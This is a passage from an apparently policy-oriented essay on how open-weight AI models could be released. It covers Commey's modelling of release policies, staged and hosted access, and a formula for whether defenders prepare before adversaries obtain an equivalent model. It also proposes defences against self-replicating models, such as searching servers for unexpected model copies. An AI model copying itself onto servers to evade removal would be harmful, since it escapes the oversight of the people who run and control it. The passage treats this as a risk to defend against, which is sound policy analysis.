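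Commey compared four policies with a more elaborate model of the same kind, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3 per cent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, the figure for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent. The user of the model also has to supply a value for the harm a catastrophe would cause, so the calculation cannot settle the dispute over self-replication.

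### Middle courses

Few of these arguments require a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ greatly in capability and risk. A rule could therefore cover a handful of advanced models and exempt the rest.

Seger and colleagues recommended staged release, which works best while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them about a week later. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) favours "reversible experimentation" where society cannot reduce a risk effectively. Hosted access is reversible because the developer can withdraw it.

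A waiting period helps only if defenders finish preparing before the model is published and before adversaries get an equivalent one elsewhere. Commey gives the probability that a typical defender will manage this:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which adversaries find an equivalent model, and τ is the waiting period in years. If defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year, a six-month wait succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and a full year about 70 per cent. If defenders take two years and adversaries three months, a one-year wait succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. A government considering a delay should therefore care at least as much about how fast hosting companies prepare as about how long the delay lasts.

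Another option is to publish only models that are well behind the best closed ones. Defenders would then have stronger tools than anyone launching the open model, and officials could study the same abilities in closed models first. DeepSeek's tiers partly follow this idea. But open models already trail by several months, so a rule requiring a six-month gap would often change nothing. Seger and colleagues also avoided the word "frontier" for the models that worried them, because a model can remain dangerous after others overtake it.

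A rule about release is therefore most useful when combined with work on defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this work adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing its capabilities or how far they have spread. For self-replication, it could mean identity checks for people who rent processors, routine searches for unexpected models on company servers, and exercises in which hosting companies hunt for copies planted on their own networks. These measures would also help against models that are already public, which a release rule cannot affect. The exercises would also begin to measure how fast people can find and remove copies, which is not yet known but is needed for both the marginal-risk test and any serious estimate of an outbreak's probability.
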